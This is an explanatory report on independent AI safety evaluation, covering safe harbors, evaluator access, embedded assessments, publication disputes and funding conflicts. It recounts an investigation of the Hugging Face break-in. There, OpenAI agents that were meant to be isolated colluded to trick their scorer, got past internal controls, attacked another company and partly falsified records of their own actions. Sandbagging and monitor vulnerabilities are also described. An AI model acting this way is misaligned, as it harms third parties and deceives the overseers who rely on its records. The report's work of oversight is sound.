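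One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection depends on a later judgment of what people did, so a criminal who ignored the reporting rules would not be protected. This answer is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because a developer that leaves a suspicious account open may learn only later that the account's owner was lying. Approving researchers in advance reduces that risk but brings back the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to end, although a university would decide who gets access. Neither safe harbor would protect researchers from criminal charges, such as charges for generating illegal images.

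### What companies and lawmakers have done since

OpenAI responded first. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor for security research to cover "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear.

HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programs for other businesses, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, makes limited exceptions to its terms of service, and supports researchers whom a third party sues over authorized work. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but adoption is optional, and HackerOne's announcement lists no adopters.

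Companies have also started to pay for reports of safety flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public (OpenAI, 2026). It rewards, for example, reports of hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which many academics study. OpenAI accepts some jailbreaks in separate, temporary programs, such as one for biological risks, but researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement. This is awkward for PhD students because they need to publish.

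*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a similar program at Anthropic, which pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. The paper criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing which reports it accepts or why. These programs help companies fix specific flaws, but they are less useful to a researcher measuring how often a model gives different advice to men and women, because that study produces a statistic rather than a single bug.

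US lawmakers and regulators have done less for researchers. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems from Section 1201 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The head of the office reasoned that an exemption would not help, because the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from copyright law (Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). That supports the case for a technical safe harbor, since a company can close an account without using copyright law. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began its next three-yearly review in June and issued proposed rules in October.

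A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers to report serious safety failures to the federal government, according to PYMNTS (2026). The government would learn more about failures that developers know of, but outside researchers who look for unknown failures would still depend on the developers' promises.

### Has safety research grown apart from academic science?

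Some critics think the larger problem is cultural. They argue that a small group that reviews its own work will mistake shared assumptions for established facts. Transformer describes a community of safety researchers, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, who often share funders, offices, friends and homes. Many publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of this community, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostility from outside.

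The most concrete evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of interpretability research. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the older field's conferences. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

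Researchers who publish without peer review defend the practice mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in frontier AI research. A review that arrives after a developer has replaced a model can't affect that model's release. The quality of peer review in computer science is also uneven. Reviewing is unpaid and demanding, and so many reviewers had ChatGPT do it for them that ICML, a leading conference, condemned the practice.

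Speed is a better reason to publish before review than to skip review. Machine learning researchers of all kinds post papers online first and submit them to a conference later, which takes extra writing time but causes no delay. Safety researchers increasingly do the same, and the growing share of safety papers at leading machine learning conferences makes it hard to argue that the field has cut itself off. That criticism is more accurate for some parts of the field, such as the largely unreviewed work on alignment safety cases.

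### A 2020 estimate of the academic contribution

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues instead that universities already do more for safety than people in the field notice. It compares academia with "EA safety", its name for work by people and organizations close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early. Estimates of the field's size usually counted only this group. The post also counts academics whose work might help control very advanced AI even if they never mention such AI, such as those who study why systems fail on noisy data.

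The post starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplies it by the share of their work that is relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps make current systems safe. S is the share of AI work that aims directly at the safety of current systems. SL is the part of this short-term safety work, CS and S combined, that also helps with the long-term problem.

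With made-up values of 80% for C, 5% for CS, 5% for S and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.9%, or 810 people out of 90,000. The post assumes that such indirect work is 80% less effective than direct work, which makes it equivalent to 162 people working directly. For comparison, it counted 37 full-time researchers among those who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018. But if SL is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 162 to 16. The post warns readers not to trust its average results and claims only that the academic contribution is probably of at least the same order of magnitude.

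Commenters mostly criticized the 80% discount. One thought the central problems needed people who were deliberately trying to solve them, and guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work by value. He also noted that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and named two from EA safety in a single year that he considered more significant. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because many academics study animals. The author agreed that weighting by value would be better, but had used headcounts because they were easier to get.

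## Independent evaluators and analysts: access and the right to publish

Some analysts compare companies using only public documents and company questionnaires. A developer can close a researcher's account, but it can't stop anyone from reading what it has already published. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three nonprofits that test frontier models, need more access, so they ask developers for unreleased models, internal records or desks in the office. Developers attach conditions in return, often including a say over what the evaluators publish.

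### Scorecards built from public information

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies overall and in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. In the July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI all failed, and Mistral came last.

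Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asks whether a company commissioned outside testing before releasing a model and, if so, from whom and on which risks. OpenAI answered that it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. Its answer doesn't cover what the testers asked for and didn't get.

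The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures what companies disclose, not how safe their models are, so a company could do well on it by openly describing weak safeguards. The index documents the evidence for its findings, and readers can follow the links and judge for themselves. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, the material on how Anthropic collects web pages cites a help article, the published report on Claude 4 and a contact address for website owners.

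The main advantage of scorecards is that companies can't opt out, so DeepSeek gets a grade whether or not it cooperates. The main weakness is that scorecards can't cover what nobody outside a company has seen. In the month when the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, OpenAI's agents got past the company's internal controls and broke into Hugging Face.

### What each level of access can show

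Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide an evaluator's access into three aspects: the model, information about it, and time. They propose the division partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

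At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the same interface as a customer or downloads an open-weight model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of METR's evaluations as partnerships with a developer, but lists its June 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement". In tests at this level, a single success proves that a model can do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a filter may have blocked the attempt or the testers may have missed the right prompt.

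At the next level of access, evaluators get a version of the model with its safeguards removed. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer. This access supports claims about what a criminal could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. The chain of thought can also reveal whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

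A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's caveat that its earlier test of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The institute argues that some serious risks cannot be found through an interface alone and that evaluators need access to a model's weights and the infrastructure around it. With the weights, researchers can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers. This evidence can strengthen or weaken a claim that a model is hiding something, but only as far as researchers can interpret it.

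Training records and interviews with staff let an outsider check the company's reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risks from its models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's later claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The claim depended on the model being unable to replace entry-level researchers easily. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. A reviewer with this access can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but still relies on the company to provide the right documents.

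The highest level of access is embedding, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) defines as access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work, usually in the developer's offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors. Embedded evaluators can test claims about the company as well as the model, such as whether its monitoring software detects a misbehaving agent and whether anyone responds to the alerts. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

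Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They say a developer should give the evaluator its reasons if it refuses a request for information, and should make a senior employee accountable for responding to the findings. They want serious unresolved problems to go to the board or a similar body.

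Deeper access can come with less freedom to publish. METR needed nobody's permission to write about DeepSeek's models, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms of METR's earlier work on GPT-4 and Claude were stricter. It worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to say it had "audited" those models.

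### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what an outsider can learn from a developer's internal records. Hugging Face could study the traces the AI agents left on its own systems, but investigators needed OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning to find out why they had attacked.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

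They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents worked together to trick the program that scored them. The attack grew out of that effort and seems to have aimed mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified parts, all of them small.

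The team had planned to stay for two days. In their second report to OpenAI, the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit, they learned that a term in the messages was an agent's name, not the name of a project phase as they had thought. If they had made only one short visit, they would have published the error in the public report.

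OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR therefore could not say whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

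Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that METR itself calls often unreliable. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR's counts are therefore best read as estimates. Its broader account of the motives of the agents under study has firmer support, because the researchers could compare it with those agents' own reasoning.

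OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

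### The dispute over who controls the reports

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

A group of AI researchers published a letter that month asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, they said frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded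 evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. If that work counts as significant, Accenture would not meet the condition on other business.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. One of those people said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by October 8. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

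Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The two versions are partly compatible, because a company that decides what counts as confidential can control much of a report without approving all of it.

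### Anthropic's terms

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague. Customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other developers could leak the architecture, but says that when an assessment really needs it, it will generally try to share it after internal approval.

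METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR considers a redaction unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives newer evaluators less access and freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-tier status and is checking the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.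 Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterward.

Anthropic starts evaluators on stricter terms because they have yet to show that they can keep secrets and do the work. That is a reasonable basis for limiting access, but a weaker one for requiring approval of a whole report, since narrow redactions would protect the secrets just as well.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners backed by decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.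 The comparison also fails because bank examiners work for the state, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Some critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

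In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say board members and senior executives knew about their contacts with outsiders.

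OpenAI says that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that an internal investigation found all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust that goes beyond what their letter describes. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

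Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, METR declined to comment, and the former employees can't prove what OpenAI told them orally. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss without exposing private or confidential information.

The dismissals could harm outside evaluation even if they were justified. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed have a reason to say less. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR was among the evaluators it announced in November.

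### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines what each will examine:

- Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
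- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models while OpenAI trains them. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Testing the third claim requires logs of what agents did inside the company, which evaluators could not get by testing models through an interface.

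OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring program was switched off for a week, Apollo could establish this from the logs. If OpenAI won't confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

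The engineer would also need to be on a list of approved contacts. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same report that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She and other researchers say this falls far short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

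Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the evaluation teams. In October, METR proposed an assessment that would ideally have given evaluators the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal.

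OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. A narrow pilot is a sensible way to start, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough for readers to see whether it answers them, but in September Altman promised more than a pilot.

### How the two arrangements compare

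The table rates the published terms by how much control they leave to the evaluator.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Low: Anthropic chooses its evaluators | Low: OpenAI chooses the organizations and can often approve individual staff |
| Scope | High: risks, incidents and company practices | Medium: set topics for each evaluator, with METR's narrower than it proposed |
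| Access | High: close to an employee's, with three excluded categories | Medium: selected models, code and records; restricted contact with staff |
| Publication | High: no veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Medium (Apollo): OpenAI can redact evidence and must confirm unverified statements by staff |

Anthropic's terms for METR are better on three of the four points, but they apply to only one organization. SecureBio would rate low on publication, since it has less freedom to publish at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate low on selection, which weakens their other ratings because an evaluator may hold back if the developer can replace it.

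### Trade secrets, security and the public's need to know

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. An evaluator who works with two rivals could reveal one company's methods to the other, even by accident, and a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals. One of Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Constant observation would protect secrets, but it would make employees less likely to speak frankly to evaluators.

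Evaluators can reduce the risk in other ways. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The METR team at Anthropic does not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off-site and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. They note that working on-site allows stronger physical security than remote testing but exposes evaluators to more sensitive information, sometimes by accident.

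Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees a test in advance can train a model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly, and considers whether cryptography or specialized hardware could protect both sides.

To judge whether a developer is careful, the public needs to know what the evaluators checked, what they found and how strong their evidence is. It rarely needs the model's architecture or code. Disclosure is harder when the evidence is itself a trade secret. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' raw reasoning was the best evidence of why they acted as they did, but OpenAI restricted it as intellectual property. Paraphrases and a statement about redactions were a workable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's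 judgment about what mattered.

METR acknowledged in its report that this judgment was made under pressure. The researchers worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by its conclusions. Clearer publication rights would not remove this pressure as long as developers decide whether an investigation happens.

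A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give a neutral investigator editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a US plane crash. The commenter suggested that if companies won't offer this voluntarily, the law should require them to submit to an investigation whenever an incident passes a set level of severity.

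## Who pays for safety research and evaluation

Money for AI safety research and evaluation comes from developers' own budgets, company grants to outsiders, philanthropy, governments and evaluation fees. Most available figures come from the organizations that spend or receive the money. The figures can't be added together because they measure different things, such as computing power, pledges and planned investment.

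### Where the money comes from

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. One exception is Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13–20. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $356 million. This is only a rough guide to safety spending, because it applies one week's share to half a year and "AI research compute" may not cover the same uses as the $5.93 billion. It also leaves out salaries, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work.

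Outsiders can't hold a company to the share of resources it promises for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as a public benefit. That commercial value gives Anthropic a reason to keep paying for the research. By the same reasoning, a company has little incentive to fund research that would help the public but not its business.

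Company grants to outsiders are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for research by academics and independent groups, started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Tech Policy Press notes that an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, so the companies did not pick the recipients directly.

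Anthropic's planned stock market listing may bring much larger sums. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* gives a valuation of $965 billion for May, which would make the stake worth about $48 billion. Together with the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' donations, the commitment comes to roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, donate to nonprofits and help workers affected by AI. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so an evaluator that accepted a grant from it would be taking money from a company it might have to assess.

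Philanthropy pays for much of the work of nonprofit evaluators. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months (CNBC, 2026). Its tax filing shows $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, but METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

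Governments make grants too. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The UK government said in February 2026 that the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Researchers funded by the project may therefore be spending a developer's money, although the institute runs it. The institute has also given money to METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

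How much evaluators charge is mostly unknown. AFP reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint effort, but these sums aren't fees, and the reports don't separate the cost of testing Anthropic's models from the cost of building Accenture's new business. Some evaluators also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Investors expect a return, which the company has to earn from customers.

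### How payment can bias a report

An evaluator that depends on a developer for future work has an incentive to judge it leniently. How strong that incentive is depends on how much the evaluator would lose by writing an unfavorable report and how likely a lenient one is to be exposed.

In this invented example, an evaluator finds a serious problem in a developer's model. The evaluator could earn $6 million in future fees from the developer, and reporting the problem would lower its chance of getting them by 50 percentage points, an expected cost of $3 million. If it understates the problem, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $10 million in penalties and lost clients, an expected cost of $1 million. The lenient report is therefore better for the evaluator's finances.

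Leniency pays whenever

(drop in the chance of future work × future fees) > (chance of exposure × penalty)

The table shows how the result changes when a third party assigns and pays for the work. In the last row, the evaluator also expects to earn $40 million from consulting for the same developer, and has a 5% risk of losing that business if it reports honestly.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency | Better for the evaluator's finances |
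|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 50% × $6 million = $3 million | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | Leniency |
| Third party assigns and pays | 0% × $6 million = $0 | $1 million | Honesty |
| Third party assigns and pays, but the evaluator also consults for the developer | 5% × $40 million = $2 million | $1 million | Leniency |

If the developer kept choosing its own evaluator, the chance of a dishonest evaluation being exposed would have to rise above 30% for honesty to be in the evaluator's interest. That would be hard for frontier models, because few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased version. Having a third party assign the evaluator avoids the problem because the developer can no longer reward or punish the evaluator, but this works only if the two have no other significant business together.

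Real evaluators also care about the truth and about their standing with colleagues, so the calculation can't predict what any one of them will do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the same pressure to CNBC when he asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavorable report. Tech Policy Press lists sources of pressure other than fees, including shares in a developer and the prospect of a job there.

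### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects auditors' honesty comes from pollution control. Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, on 473 of these plants.

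About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

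Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest drop given how much emissions normally vary between plants. Most of the drop came from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk from an honest report.

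The experiment was randomized, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. But the plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A fund that assigned AI evaluators but never checked their work might therefore achieve much less.

Pollution audits are also easier to check than AI evaluations. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the reading with a legal limit. Most AI tests have no agreed limit, and a developer may change its model in the meantime. A second team could still repeat an evaluation if the developer kept a fixed copy of the model and the first team recorded exactly what it did.

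Random assignment also requires a large supply of auditors. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure the same pollutants, but only a few organizations can test whether a frontier model would deceive its developer. A fund might find only one or two with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The Gujarat plants also had a regulator that could punish them. A more honest evaluation gives a developer less reason to change its behavior if no authority acts on the report.

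### Credit ratings and Enron

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a package of mortgage loans paid an agency to rate it. If the agency did not give it the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another agency, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Agencies gave AAA ratings to packages of risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

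This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because the agencies also used poor models of how house prices might fall together and would have made some of their mistakes whoever paid them. But the case shows how competition can make the problem worse. An honest agency that kept to strict standards lost business to agencies with looser ones.

The danger for AI is likely to grow once a favorable report has legal value. Banks needed good ratings because many investors could buy only highly rated securities. A developer can usually release a model today without an outside evaluator's approval, so it has less to gain from shopping around. If a law required approval before release, or protected companies from lawsuits once they had it, developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

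An auditor's other business with a client can matter as much as the audit fee. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit.

### METR, Accenture and FrontierMath

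METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics say its donors tie it to Anthropic. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR receives money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, through two philanthropic organizations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim but said it had not evaluated whether it was true.

Some parts of the allegation have better support than others. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. It later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to his organization. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient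 Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that pass on other donors' money.

Critics also point to personal ties. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. These connections show how hard it is for a nonprofit in a small field to find large donors with no connection to the companies it studies, but they do not show that a donor influenced a METR report. METR could answer part of the criticism by publishing the amount each donor gives.

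METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder described an earlier policy that allowed donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. It still accepts free use of the companies' models for its research, engineering and evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

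Accenture's position is closer to the last row of the table. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies also have a business partnership, announced in December 2025. Accenture plans to invest its own money in evaluation as well, and Anthropic is its first client for embedded work. An unfavorable report could therefore jeopardize the fee, the partnership and the launch of a new business.

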